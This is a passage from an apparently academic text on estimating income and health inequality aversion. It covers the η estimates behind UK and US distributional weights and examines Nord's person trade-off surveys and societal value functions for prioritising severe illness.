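An even chance of an income of £25,000 or £100,000 should be just as good to someone as a certain income of £62,500 if their utility is a straight line, £50,000 if η is 1 and £40,000 if η is 2. People make real choices of this kind when they buy insurance. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so cover is worth buying only for people with concave utility. The share of their wealth that they insure at a given price indicates how concave it is. The economists Ben Groom and David Maddison used UK data on insurance other than health and life cover to estimate η at 2.19. The technical annexes of the *Green Book Discount Rate Review* treat this as indirect evidence, because demand for insurance also depends on the other risks people face, their spare cash, the terms of the contract and how well they understand it.

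Saving reveals how much people dislike an uneven path of consumption. In the standard model,

growth of consumption ≈ (r − δ) / η,

where r is the real interest rate and δ is the rate at which people discount later well-being merely because it is later. If r is 4 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, consumption grows by 3 per cent a year when η is 1 but by only 1.5 per cent when η is 2, because people with a more sharply curved utility function are less willing to consume little now and a lot later. Groom and Maddison estimated η at about 1.6 from UK consumption and interest rates. But these totals combine very different households, some of which would like to borrow and can't, and they also reflect taxes and expectations.

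Tax schedules record a collective decision. Suppose a legislature sets income tax so that everybody loses the same amount of well-being by paying it. If someone with income y pays T(y), then

u(y) − u(y − T(y)) = k

for every taxpayer. Differentiating this, with u′(x) = x^(−η), gives

η = log(1 − marginal tax rate) / log(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax, and 30 per cent of the last pound, the implied η is 1.6. A flat tax implies an η of exactly 1. Groom and Maddison obtained 1.515 from a recent UK tax schedule and about 1.57 from schedules between 1949 and 2010.

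However, legislators also care about revenue, work incentives, tax avoidance and votes, and nobody can test whether they aim at equal sacrifice without first assuming a utility curve. A utilitarian legislature would instead minimise total sacrifice, which, if we ignore incentives, means taxing only the richest until their incomes fall to a common level. If legislators give priority to the worse off, they will choose a more progressive tax schedule, so the estimate will be closer to ε than to η.

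Life-satisfaction surveys come closest to measuring well-being itself. In *The marginal utility of income* (2008), Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used these surveys to find the value of η that best fits the relationship between people's incomes and their reported satisfaction. For the British Household Panel Survey, the estimate is 1.32, so each doubling of income adds about four-fifths as much satisfaction as the one before. The confidence interval includes 1, the value at which every doubling adds the same amount.

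This method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the scale is the same gain in well-being as a step from 8 to 9, and that everyone uses the scale the same way. If contented people hesitate to give themselves a 9 or a 10, the curve will flatten at high incomes even if extra money adds just as much to their well-being. People may also get used to a higher income, or be satisfied because of something that often comes with it, such as good health.

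| Evidence from the UK | Estimate of η | Weight on a pound at half the median income |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 2.50 |
| Recent tax schedule | 1.515 | 2.86 |
| Saving | 1.584 | 3.00 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 4.56 |

Groom and Maddison could not reject the hypothesis that the different methods all measure the same number. Their pooled estimate is 1.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. Allowing the true value to differ between methods gives an estimate of 1.59 and a wider interval of 1.36 to 1.83. Failing to find a difference is weak support for pooling, since people could dislike risk and uneven consumption to similar degrees even if neither dislike reflects how much an extra pound benefits them.

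Although Groom helped produce those estimates, Freeman and Groom recommend a lower value, 1.25. They give more weight to tax schedules, life satisfaction and expert opinion than to private decisions about risk and saving. Experts disagree about the value. In a survey of economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, the mean recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1. The median in Freeman and Groom's own survey was also 1, but among the academic experts it was 1.4. Freeman and Groom present their figure as "a deliberate social calibration" rather than a measurement. Their choice is defensible, but it means that a parameter that was supposed to be purely factual already includes a moral judgement.

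### Weights in government appraisal

The Green Book is the UK government's guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of its proposals. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) gives this formula for weighting a change in a group's income:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts must first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A pound to a group on half the median then counts 2.46 times as much as a pound to a group on the median, and a pound to a group on twice the median counts 0.41 times as much. If a scheme costs the group on twice the median £1 million and brings the group on half the median £600,000, it has a net cost of £400,000 without weights but a net benefit of about £1.07 million with them. Analysts must show decision makers both figures.

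The Treasury also uses η to compare people at different dates. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will do them less good, so the government's discount rate includes η times the expected growth rate of consumption. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets η at 1 for this purpose, rather than the 1.3 used in the weights. With growth at 2 per cent and another 1.5 per cent for time preference and catastrophic risk, that gave a discount rate of 3.5 per cent. An η of 1.3 would have given 4.1 per cent.

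A government could reasonably use two values, because someone might object more to inequality between people alive today than to inequality between generations. Freeman and Groom accept that the two concepts differ, but in June 2026 they recommended 1.25 for both, as a convention that would make appraisals simpler and more transparent. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and had cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent. Using 1.25 instead of 1.3 would change the weights only slightly. A pound at half the median income would count 2.38 times as much as a pound at the median, instead of 2.46 times.

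In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted the same kind of formula in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. It set the exponent at 1.4, so a dollar counts 2.64 times as much for someone with half the median income as for someone with the median income. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

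Supporters of weighting think it corrects the unit of measurement. Cost-benefit analysts normally value an effect by what people would pay for it, and rich people can pay more for the same improvement in their lives. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that with weights, a recorded dollar represents the same amount of well-being whoever receives it. This is a utilitarian argument and gives no extra priority to the worse off.

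*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that the weights assume everyone has the same utility function and could cause substantial inefficiency when agencies apply them to property losses. With an exponent of 1.4, a flood barrier that saves $150,000 of property for people on half the median income would rank above one that saves $1 million for people on twice the median. The richer owners could pay the poorer ones far more than $150,000 to get the other barrier built instead, and everyone would be better off. Defenders can reply that such payments rarely happen. Critics usually answer that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits and choose regulations by their unweighted value, an argument that is strongest when the government actually makes the transfers.

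The same article warns of inequities when agencies weight reductions in the risk of death. Richer people will pay more for a given reduction, but everyone's safety would count equally only if this willingness rose with income as fast as the weight fell, and the article argues that the evidence does not support this. Suppose people with twice the median income will pay 1.5 times as much for safety. Their weight at an exponent of 1.4 is 0.38, so protecting one of them would count only 0.57 times as much as protecting someone on the median income.

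### Surveys about redistribution

Respondents in leaky-bucket surveys say how much of a transfer from a richer to a poorer person they would allow to go to waste. If the richer person has R times the income and respondents accept a loss of a share L, then

ε = −log(1 − L) / log R.

When one person has twice as much as the other, accepting a loss of up to 58, 65 or 75 per cent of a small transfer from the richer to the poorer implies an ε of 1.25, 1.5 or 2, respectively.

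The formula assumes that the transfer is very small, but survey questions often describe large ones. Suppose a question describes taking £10,000 from someone with £40,000 to help someone with £20,000. A respondent whose ε is 1 should accept a loss of only a third of the money, because the gap between the two people narrows as the money moves. An analyst who puts that answer into the formula will conclude that ε is 0.58. Respondents may also be thinking about whether the rich person earned the money, whether they would pay or receive such a transfer themselves, or whether they trust the government to carry it out. Since the question is hypothetical, they can also give generous answers without losing any money.

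Even a perfectly careful answer reveals only ε, because the question is about money. To find γ, the analyst has to remove the part that comes from η. With power functions and η below 1,

γ = (ε − η) / (1 − η).

A small error in η then becomes a large error in γ. If ε is 0.75, γ is 0.5 when η is 0.5, but 0.17 when η is 0.7. Most estimates of η are above 1, where the formula doesn't apply. The estimate of γ then depends on the constant the planner adds to make well-being positive.

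Other surveys put respondents behind a veil of ignorance, asking them to choose between societies without knowing which position they, or an imaginary grandchild, will occupy. If every position is equally likely, a society in which half the people have £25,000 and half have £100,000 presents the same gamble as before. Someone who thinks it just as good as a society where everybody has £50,000 therefore has an η of 1, provided they care only about their own outcome. On that assumption, the survey measures aversion to risk, not γ. If a respondent also considers the other members of the society, their answer will reflect both.

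Fredrik Carlsson, Dinky Daruvala and Olof Johansson-Stenman (2005) tried to separate these motives in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* They had people choose between lotteries within a given society, where only risk was at stake, and between societies in which the grandchild's income was known and only the inequality around it varied. Median relative risk aversion, which corresponds to η, was between 2 and 3. Most people would also give up some of the grandchild's income for a more equal society. This shows a concern with inequality beyond risk, but not necessarily a priority for the worse off. Respondents may have expected a more equal society to have less crime, for example, which would benefit the grandchild too.

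Freeman and Groom note that estimates vary widely with the context. Those from domestic taxes mostly lie between 1 and 2. Experiments on risk and inequality can produce values well above that range, while estimates from foreign aid can be below 1. The low aid estimates may arise because voters feel stronger obligations to fellow citizens, which a function that treats everyone alike cannot represent. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that voters care less about poverty abroad.

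### Aversion to inequality in health

Curvature estimated from income does not apply to health. The UK Treasury discounts future health benefits at a lower rate than money because an extra year of life does not become less valuable to people as they get richer. Health planners who want to favour the worse off therefore need a separate estimate for health.

Analysts use estimates of the curvature in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which extends the usual comparison of costs and QALYs by asking who gains and who loses. They first estimate how many years of full health people in different social groups can expect over their lives. They then add the QALYs a programme would bring each group and subtract those the group would lose because the money is no longer available for other care. Finally, they compare the resulting distributions, usually with Atkinson's or Kolm's function. Suppose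 one screening programme adds 300 QALYs among the richest fifth of the population and 100 among the poorest, while another adds 100 and 200. The first produces more health in total, but the second is better if a QALY counts more than twice as much for the poorest fifth as for the richest.

Matthew Robson and colleagues (2017) estimated this weight in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. In an online survey, 246 members of the public compared programmes that offered different health gains to the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The researchers varied the gains to find the point at which each respondent would switch programmes, then solved for the parameter that would make the two programmes equally good at that point. The median parameter was 10.95 for Atkinson's function and 0.15 for Kolm's. At the levels of health in England at the time, these values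 make a gain to the poorest fifth count six to seven times as much as the same gain to the richest.

An ε of 10.95 for lifetime health is less extreme than it seems beside 1.3 for income, because lifetime health varies much less than income. If the poorest fifth can expect 62 years of full health and the richest 74, the ratio is only 1.19, and it takes a high power to turn that into a weight of 7. Two equal groups with 62 and 74 years would be as well off as if everyone had 65.4 years, the equally distributed equivalent. This is 2.6 years below the average, which is a substantial but not absurd sacrifice.

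The parameter produces absurd weights when planners apply it to larger gaps. It gives almost 2,000 times as much weight to the gains of someone who will have 35 years of full health as to those of someone who will have 70. Kolm's function gives about 190 times as much. The survey covers only groups 12 years apart, so at larger gaps the weight depends mainly on which formula the analyst chose.

The labels may also have influenced the answers, since respondents who favoured the poorest fifth may have wanted to compensate them for being poor, not for being less healthy. In *Aversion to health inequality* (2024), Robson, Owen O'Donnell and Tom Van Ourti varied what 337 UK adults knew about people's incomes. The median participant was strongly averse to health inequality even without information about income, and more so when the less healthy people were also poorer. Planners who use the 2017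 weights and then separately favour poor areas could therefore count poverty twice.

### Counting the same curve twice

Any survey meant to measure γ has a deeper problem. Greene and Baron concluded that people treat utility ratings as if they were another good. If respondents do this, they apply diminishing returns a second time, because the ratings already include them.

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, and well-being is the square root of income. A utilitarian would give an extra pound twice as much weight if it went to the poorer person. A survey then asks the same utilitarian about well-being levels of 3.2 and 6.3. They aren't used to thinking in units of well-being, so they treat the numbers as something like incomes and apply the square root again. The analyst concludes that γ is 0.5 and multiplies the original weight of 2 by 1.41, to get 2.83. A government that used this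 weight would accept losing up to 65 per cent of the money it transferred from the richer person to the poorer one, although the respondent would accept losing at most 50 per cent.

Health surveys can produce the same error. Respondents may give less weight to years after 74 because they imagine pain and frailty. But the survey is about years of full health, and a QALY calculation has already reduced the value of years in poor health. Surveys on how severity of illness affects priority, including the person trade-off studies by the health economist Erik Nord, may have a similar problem.

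One response is to measure the two curves separately, as Han Bleichrodt, Jason Doctor and Elly Stolk (2005) did in *A nonparametric elicitation of the equity-efficiency trade-off in cost-utility analysis*. In their model, each person's QALYs are converted to utility and then weighted by the person's rank. Respondents first make choices that identify QALY amounts equally spaced in utility. They then choose between distributions of those amounts, and these choices determine the weights. Because the amounts are equally spaced in utility, diminishing utility cannot explain the weights. Respondents' choices still gave extra weight to the worse off.

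This is good evidence that people's concern for the worse off is not just confusion about diminishing returns, but it doesn't give a prioritarian an estimate of γ. Prioritarians care about people's absolute level, not their rank. Because the utility curve also comes from choices about other people, any priority based on level would appear in that curve. The correction may therefore remove part of what a prioritarian wants to measure.

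Defenders of survey evidence can also point out that double counting occurs only when someone estimates a curve that already includes diminishing returns and then applies it on top of another curve for the same thing. A planner who asks about income and applies the resulting ε directly to income uses only one curve, and need not know how much of ε comes from η and how much from γ. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis likewise applies its parameter directly to the years of health that respondents were asked about. This reply works only for a planner who allocates the resource the survey asked about and treats everyone as having the same utility curve, although Ana and Bo have different ones.

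The UK and US income weights avoid the problem differently, by leaving γ out. But a government that added a priority function to an η derived from tax schedules would risk the same problem, since voters' concern for the worse off may already have made those schedules more progressive. To reduce that risk, it could estimate η from life satisfaction, which does not depend on anyone's view of fairness, and ask the public about people who have the same income but unequal well-being. If respondents favored the worse-off person, diminishing returns to money could not explain their preference, unless they thought that person also needed the money more.

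## Nord's case for weighting health gains by severity

Since the early 1990s the Norwegian health economist Erik Nord has asked politicians, doctors, students and members of the public which patients a health service should help when it cannot help everyone. Many would give up some QALYs to help people who are more seriously ill. Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999) built on such answers in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*, which sets out a method they called cost-value analysis. Planners who use it still compare treatments by cost, but they replace total QALYs with an estimate of how much society values the health gains.

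### From individual utility to societal value

The argument starts from what a QALY weight measures. POST puts Helen's quality of life at 0.61 on a scale from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. Researchers usually find such weights by asking people about their own lives. In a time trade-off, someone who thinks ten years with an illness would be as good as seven years in full health gives the illness a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, people say how large a risk of death they would accept for a cure. Neither question mentions anyone else, so the answers show only what a state of health is worth to the person in it, which Nord and colleagues call individual utility.

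A public health service has to choose between people, and what they say about their own lives cannot show whether society values equal gains equally regardless of who gets them. Nord and colleagues therefore distinguish individual utility from societal value, which also depends on how fair people think it is to help one group of patients before another.

They hold that the public has two concerns about fairness that QALYs leave out. People want to give priority to patients who are severely ill before treatment. They are also reluctant to penalise patients who have less potential for health, meaning those whom treatment cannot bring as close to full health. Suppose two groups of patients both have a quality of life of 0.4. Treatment would raise the first group to 0.9 but the second only to 0.6, because its members also have an incurable disability. Treating someone in the first group is then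 worth 2.5 times as much in QALYs. Someone with the second concern would object that the disabled patients are just as ill and would get all the improvement possible for them. In *Cost-Value Analysis of Health Interventions* (2015), Nord lists a further concern, that everybody has the same right to treatment that prevents premature death.

If the public holds these views, and a public service should respect them, planners need a way to convert individual utility into societal value. Nord and colleagues propose asking patients and former patients how good or bad a condition is, since they have lived with it, and asking the general population how to divide care between patients. A utilitarian can accept the distinction between utility and value and still count every unit of utility equally. The case for weights therefore depends on what the public believes and on whether those beliefs should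 determine how care is divided.

### The person trade-off

Nord's main tool for finding out what the public believes is the person trade-off, a survey question about numbers of patients. A simple version might read:

*You can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A raises the quality of life of 100 patients from 0.1 to 0.3 for a year. Programme B raises other patients from 0.7 to 0.9 for a year. How many patients would programme B have to treat for the two programmes to be equally good?*

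Real surveys describe the states of health in words. Someone who cares only about the total would answer 100, because both gains are 0.2. If a respondent answers 250, one gain in programme A is worth 2.5 gains in programme B, so the severity weight is 2.5. When the gains differ in size, the analyst must also correct for that:

weight = (patients in B × gain per patient in B) / (patients in A × gain per patient in A).

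If programme B raised its patients by 0.4 each and the respondent still answered 250, the weight would be 5.

People find it hard to name a number unprompted, so some surveys reach one through a series of choices. Hayes, Radu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, began with 100 patients in each of two groups and asked which group the respondent would treat. After each choice they added patients to the other group, until the respondent was indifferent between the two. A respondent who was indifferent between treating 150 less severely ill patients and 100 more severely ill ones gave the more severely ill a weight of 1.5. The search stopped at 1,000 patients, so no weight could exceed 10.

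Another version compares curing people with saving lives. *Severity as an independent determinant of the Social Value* (Richardson, McKie and colleagues, 2007) reviews a joint Norwegian and Australian survey from 1993 that compared two health units. One would save ten people from dying and restore them to full health. The other would cure people who used a wheelchair, were in pain most of the time and could not work. The median Norwegian thought 50 cures were as valuable as saving the ten lives. If saving a life is worth 1, each cure is worth 10/50, or 0.2, and the value of living in that state is 0.8. For people who walked with crutches, had occasional light pain and could not work, the median was 110 cures, which puts the value of that state at 0.91.

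From several such surveys Nord derived rules of thumb, which Richardson and colleagues report.

| Health problem | Example | Societal value of the state | Cures equal to saving one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Uses a wheelchair, in pain most of the time, cannot work | 0.65–0.85 | About 3–6 |
| Considerable | Walks with crutches, occasional light pain, cannot work | 0.90–0.94 | About 10–15 |
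| Moderate | Has difficulty moving about outdoors, slight discomfort, can do some work | 0.98–0.995 | 50–200 |

### The societal value function

These values lie much closer to 1 than most estimates of individual utility. In a Spanish survey that Richardson and colleagues describe, 30 economics students valued a state in which someone has some trouble walking, cannot carry out their usual activities and is moderately anxious or depressed. It scored 0.52 when the students marked it on a scale, 0.81 in a standard gamble and 0.95 in a person trade-off. Saving one life would therefore be worth as much as curing two people of this state according to the first method, five according to the second and 20 according to the third.

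The societal value function converts utility, u, into societal value, v. It is a concave curve that runs from 0 at death to 1 at full health. Because the total rise is fixed, assigning more value to improvements from very bad states leaves less for improvements from better states. Most states above the middle of the utility scale therefore lie close together near the top of the value scale, which Nord calls upper-end compression.

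The square root function, v = √u, illustrates the weighting, though Nord did not propose it. With this function, a gain from 0.1 to 0.3 is worth 0.548 − 0.316 = 0.232 and a gain from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth 0.949 − 0.837 = 0.112, so the more severely ill patient's gain counts 2.07 times as much. Nord and Johansen (2015), in *Transforming EQ-5D utilities for use in cost–value analysis of health programs*, fitted a value function of this general shape to survey data and offered two plausible versions, both more sharply curved than the square root. The figures below for these two versions use increments from Richardson and Iezzi (2014), *How important is Severity for the Evaluation of Health Services*.

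| | Plain QALYs | v = √u | Nord and Johansen, milder curve | Nord and Johansen, sharper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Gain from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Weight on the first gain relative to the second | 1 | 2.1 | About 3.4 | About 5 |
| Value of living at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The function has the same form as a prioritarian's g, and the square root corresponds to a γ of ½. But its input is a patient's health at one time, whereas Adler and Holtug apply g to lifetime well-being. A patient who is very ill now may have had a long and healthy life.

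A concave curve helps people with limited potential much less. Of the two groups who start at 0.4, the one that reaches 0.9 gains 2.5 times as much as the one that reaches 0.6. The square root reduces this ratio to 2.2, and Nord and Johansen's sharper curve reduces it only to about 1.9. A planner who wanted to rank the groups equally would have to give the disabled group's gains an additional weight. Nord and colleagues therefore use equity weights for potential as well as severity.

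### Saving a disabled person's life

Plain QALYs also give less value to saving people who will have a disability after treatment. If a permanent disability puts quality of life at 0.7, a year of life for ten disabled people counts the same as a year for seven people in full health. Compressing the top of the value scale narrows this gap. The value of a year at 0.7 rises to 0.84 with the square root and 0.92 with Nord and Johansen's sharper curve, so ten disabled people count as much as 8.4 or 9.2 people in full health.

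Nord and colleagues want each year of life gained by someone who is chronically ill or disabled to count as a full year, provided that the person would rather live it than be dead. On this view, a disability does not weaken someone's claim to rescue, just as unusual happiness would not strengthen a healthy person's claim.

No sensible value function can produce that result alone. For living at 0.7 to have a value of 1, the curve would have to be flat from 0.7 to full health, and curing the disability would be worth nothing. The rule must therefore apply only to extending life, while the curve still applies to improvements in health. But with the square root, saving a disabled person's life for a year scores 1 and curing the disability in the same year adds 0.16, so doing both scores more than saving someone who was healthy all along.

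The rule also conflicts with prioritarianism. Suppose that Kim and Lee will both die without a drug, and there is only one dose. Kim would live in full health, at 1, and Lee at 0.7. Under the rule, it is equally good to save either. But by anonymity, the outcome in which Kim lives at 1 and Lee dies is as good as one in which Lee lives at 1 and Kim dies. By the strong Pareto condition, the latter is better than the outcome in which Lee lives at 0.7 and Kim dies. So the outcome in which Kim lives is better than the one in which Lee lives at 0.7. Every prioritarian accepts both conditions, however concave g is. A defender of the rule can answer that these conditions rank outcomes, while the rule concerns what each patient is entitled to ask of a public service. That position is coherent, but a concave function can't represent it.

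### How much the public cares about severity

Early surveys suggested very large weights for severity. Richardson and colleagues report that in a 1991 survey, Norwegians thought that curing one person who had strong pain, was depressed and could not work or enjoy leisure was as valuable as curing 50 people who had moderate pain and could not work. The respondents' own ratings of the two states implied that curing two of the less severely ill people would be equally valuable.

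Nord and Johansen (2014), in *Concerns for severity in priority setting in health care*, later reviewed the surveys that measured how strong this preference is. Hayes and colleagues summarise the review's central result as a ratio of between 2 and 3, meaning that a unit of health for someone in a more severe state was worth as much as two or three units for someone in a less severe one. Individual estimates ranged from below 1, which gives priority to the less severely ill, to more than 100. Nord and Johansen attribute this spread to differences in methods and samples, and think that countries may also differ in how much people care about severity.

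To derive a curve from the central ratio, we also need to know the patients' starting levels. A ratio of 2.5 for small gains implies a γ of 0.66 if the patients start at 0.2 and 0.8, but 1.32 if they start at 0.4 and 0.8. Nord and Johansen's 2015 paper is more useful because it records these levels. It covers 116 comparisons from 20 studies in nine countries, published between 1978 and 2010. The comparisons show quite strong concern for severity across countries, types of respondent and ways of asking. But Richardson and Iezzi relay the caveat that the fitted curve describes successive improvements in someone who was facing death, and people may value the same improvements differently in a patient who was never in danger of dying.

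Jeff Richardson, another of the 1999 co-authors, tried to test whether severity matters apart from the size of the benefit. In 1997 he gave 78 Melbourne students a choice between treating illness A, which confined people to bed in extreme discomfort, and illness B, which caused moderate pain or discomfort. To keep the benefits equal, he told the students to suppose they would pay $30,000, or give up a year of life, for either treatment. Even so, 57 per cent gave priority to illness A and 16 per cent to illness B. When Richardson asked how many patients with illness B would be worth 100 with illness A, the median answer was 200 and the mean 318.

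Richardson and colleagues then used interviews from 2004 with 430 people in Melbourne. They measured individual utility with time trade-offs and societal value with person trade-offs, and fitted the formula

value = (gain in utility)^α × (severity before treatment)^β,

where severity is 1 minus the patient's initial utility. If severity did not matter, β would be zero. Their preferred estimates are 0.47 for α and 0.46 for β. A gain of 0.2 is then worth 0.22 to someone who starts at 0.8 and 0.47 to someone who would otherwise die, just over twice as much. Since α is below 1, large gains also count for less than their size suggests. From the same starting point, a gain 2.5 times as large counts only about 1.5 times as much, which fits a reluctance to penalise people with less potential to improve.

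The study is decent evidence that severity matters to people, but poor evidence of how much it matters. Some respondents gave implausible answers, and the researchers removed so many that only 237 of 819 observations remained, though they report that the results are insensitive to these exclusions. Their estimates of β from individual answers are all positive, but range from 0.12 to 0.46 depending on the statistical model and the data. At the lower end, a gain that starts from death is worth only 1.2 times as much as the same gain starting from 0.8.

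Richardson and Iezzi found an effect using a different kind of question, one that avoids large numbers of patients. They asked 94 people to divide a budget between saving a person from death but leaving them in poor health, and restoring that person to full health. From the answers, they estimated that raising a dying patient's utility to 0.1 has a value of 0.30, which is between the 0.25 and 0.36 given by Nord and Johansen's two curves. The sample was small and they call the instrument experimental, but the agreement makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from the wording of the person trade-off.

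The largest recent person trade-off survey in Britain found weaker preferences for favouring the severely ill than the early Norwegian surveys did. Hayes and colleagues questioned 990 people in England and Wales, with funding from the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. They defined severity as the proportion of future health that patients would lose without a new treatment, and compared each group of patients with one that would lose 20 per cent.

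| Share of future health lost | 30% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.61 |

The researchers take this to show that concern for severity levels off once patients lose about 65 per cent of their future health. Another explanation is that respondents stuck to their first answer, which would also produce a flat line. In pilot interviews, people anchored on earlier questions whatever the order, and the final survey always began with the most severe group.

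### Framing and the measurement of benefit

Small changes in a question can remove much of the preference for treating the severely ill. In 1993 Nord asked 150 Norwegian politicians to divide new money between a severe illness that treatment would help a little and a moderate one that treatment would help considerably. Thirty-eight per cent put the severe illness first, 45 per cent wanted to split the money evenly, and only 11 per cent chose the option that would produce the most health. Peter Ubel, another of Nord's co-authors, put a similar question to 479 prospective jurors in the United States, and 26 per cent gave priority to the severely ill and 9 per cent to the moderately ill. When he reminded people how much each group would improve, the share favouring the severely ill fell to 6 per cent and the share favouring the moderately ill rose to 21 per cent. When he did not allow an even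 split, only a small majority chose the severely ill.

An even split is hard to interpret because some people who choose it may think that both groups deserve a share, while others may want to avoid a painful choice. Ubel concluded that people care about severity but that planners should be cautious about calculating weights from their answers. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?* (Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues, 2017), a review that also covers severity, similarly finds consistent support for giving priority to severe illness, but the size of the preference depends heavily on study design.

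Responses to the person trade-off can also reflect a dislike of adding up small benefits rather than a concern with severity. Ubel and others used the ratings of 42 economics students to work out, for each student, how many cures of a minor condition should equal ten cures of a worse one. Although the two options were equally good by each student's own ratings, 38 of the 42 preferred to treat people with damaged knee ligaments rather than the larger group with cysts on their hands. They may have favoured the knee patients for being worse off, but each knee patient also stood to gain more. Someone who refuses to let many small benefits outweigh a few large ones would have made the same choice even without caring about severity.

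A cleaner test compares equal gains from different starting points, but it is hard to be sure that respondents see the gains as equal. Nord used a seven-level scale of disability, from no problems with walking to completely bedridden, whose steps his subjects judged to be roughly equal. Ten colleagues at an Oslo institute valued moving 17 patients up two levels, from 6 to 4, about as highly as moving 16 patients up four levels, from 5 to 1. If the steps were equal, a unit of improvement counted nearly twice as much for the more severely disabled. But part of that preference was for a bigger benefit if the step from being partly bedridden to sitting up was larger than the rest. In *Measuring concerns for severity*, Nord (2012) re-examined an eight-point scale used in several Norwegian studies and found that some of its intervals were unequal. He judged that the deviations did not significantly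 affect earlier findings, though he called for larger and more representative samples.

Most surveys also use average utilities, which ignore how much people disagree about how bad particular illnesses are. Someone who dreads immobility more than the average person will see a larger gain in helping a bedridden patient, and the analyst will mistake this for concern for severity. To avoid this, Torjusen, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?*, first asked Norwegian respondents to value the health states themselves. They then used each person's values to construct choices between a group that started in worse health and gained less and a group that started in better health and gained more. The 468 people who completed this part responded to the size of the gain but not to how badly off the patients were. On average, they slightly favoured the better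 off.

Torjusen and colleagues' survey is the most direct challenge to Nord's evidence, because it comes from his own country and avoids a flaw that most of the earlier surveys share, but it is not enough on its own to overturn them. The researchers had to exclude more than a fifth of the people they interviewed, and their sample was younger, more female and more educated than the population. Their questions also left out gains in length of life, where concern for the severely ill might be stronger. Another recent Norwegian survey, *Inequality Aversion in Health*, found that most respondents would give up some total health for the worse off. At its median Atkinson parameter of 3.52, a gain to someone with four-fifths of another person's health counts 2.2 times as much as the same gain to that other person. But the same people's answers to two sets of tasks gave parameters that did not convincingly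 agree, so a planner could not rely on either.

### Inconsistent rankings

Planners could go wrong by multiplying a patient's whole gain by the severity weight for the starting point, even if they knew the right weight for every starting point. The economist Lars Peter Østerdal showed this in 2003 with two patients, one facing death and the other at 0.5. Programme 1 raises the dying patient to 0.5 and the other to full health. Programme 2 raises the dying patient to full health and leaves the other at 0.5. Each programme ends with one patient at 1 and one at 0.5, so planners have no reason to prefer either if patients count equally.

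| | Dying patient | Other patient | Weights from Nord and colleagues (1999) | v = √u | Richardson and Iezzi's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Programme 2 | 0 to 1 | Stays at 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights from the 1999 paper favour programme 2. Nord and colleagues replied that the single patient's whole improvement gets the very high weight for saving life, whereas half of the improvement in programme 1 gets a lower weight. This explains the difference but gives no reason to prefer programme 2. It is odd to value the last part of a patient's recovery as if they were still close to death.

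A concave value function removes the problem. The planner uses it to convert each patient's utility before and after treatment into a value, so later improvements count for less and the total change depends only on where patients start and finish. This is a strong reason to prefer the function to a table of severity weights, though the two can look like versions of the same idea.

Richardson and Iezzi's formula, which fits the choices people made in their survey, has the opposite fault and favours programme 1. It gives disproportionate value to the first improvement from any starting point. If a patient went from death to full health in five equal steps and a planner assessed each step separately, the total value would be about 1.8, compared with 1 for the same recovery in one step. A service could then nearly double the value credited to it by dividing treatment into stages. Richardson and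 Iezzi note that using a single curve for everyone would make the values consistent, but would no longer match what their respondents wanted.

Answers to person trade-offs can be inconsistent in another way. If one cure of illness A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A should be worth six of C. Michaël Schwarzinger, Nord and two colleagues reported in 2004 that people's answers do not multiply in this way. The weight for A relative to C therefore depends on whether the analyst asks about it directly or works it out through B. Planners can get a consistent rule by fitting one smooth curve to many answers, as Nord and Johansen did, but the public's preferences remain inconsistent.

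### Whether public opinion can justify a weight

A survey can show that people want to give priority to the severely ill without showing that they are right. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against the "naturalistic fallacy" of moving directly from what people prefer to what policy should be. They still think population values should strongly influence policy when there are no ethical or political objections. Hayes and colleagues argue on democratic grounds that agencies deciding on health care act on behalf of a society and should reflect its values.

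That reason is strongest for opinions that people still hold after learning what they would have to give up. The Cancer Drugs Fund in England assumed that the public valued health gains for cancer patients up to twice as highly as other gains. Morrell and colleagues found only two British studies that made people choose between cancer patients and greater health gains elsewhere, and their results conflicted. There is more evidence that people care about severity, but this concern also weakens when the trade-off is clear. In an Australian survey of 3,080 adults that Morrell and colleagues review, most people preferred to spend money on severe illness, but support shifted towards moderate illness when treatment for it would work better.

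The public also has preferences that no single weight could satisfy. In the survey by Hayes and colleagues, 60 per cent agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on patients with more severe conditions, and 65 per cent agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible regardless of who receives it. People also disagree widely with each other. In the Norwegian half of the 1993 survey, 42 per cent of those asked about the patients on crutches wanted at least 1,000 cures before they would give up saving ten lives, and 9 per cent wanted only ten. The median of 110 lies between these groups and reflects the views of few people in either.

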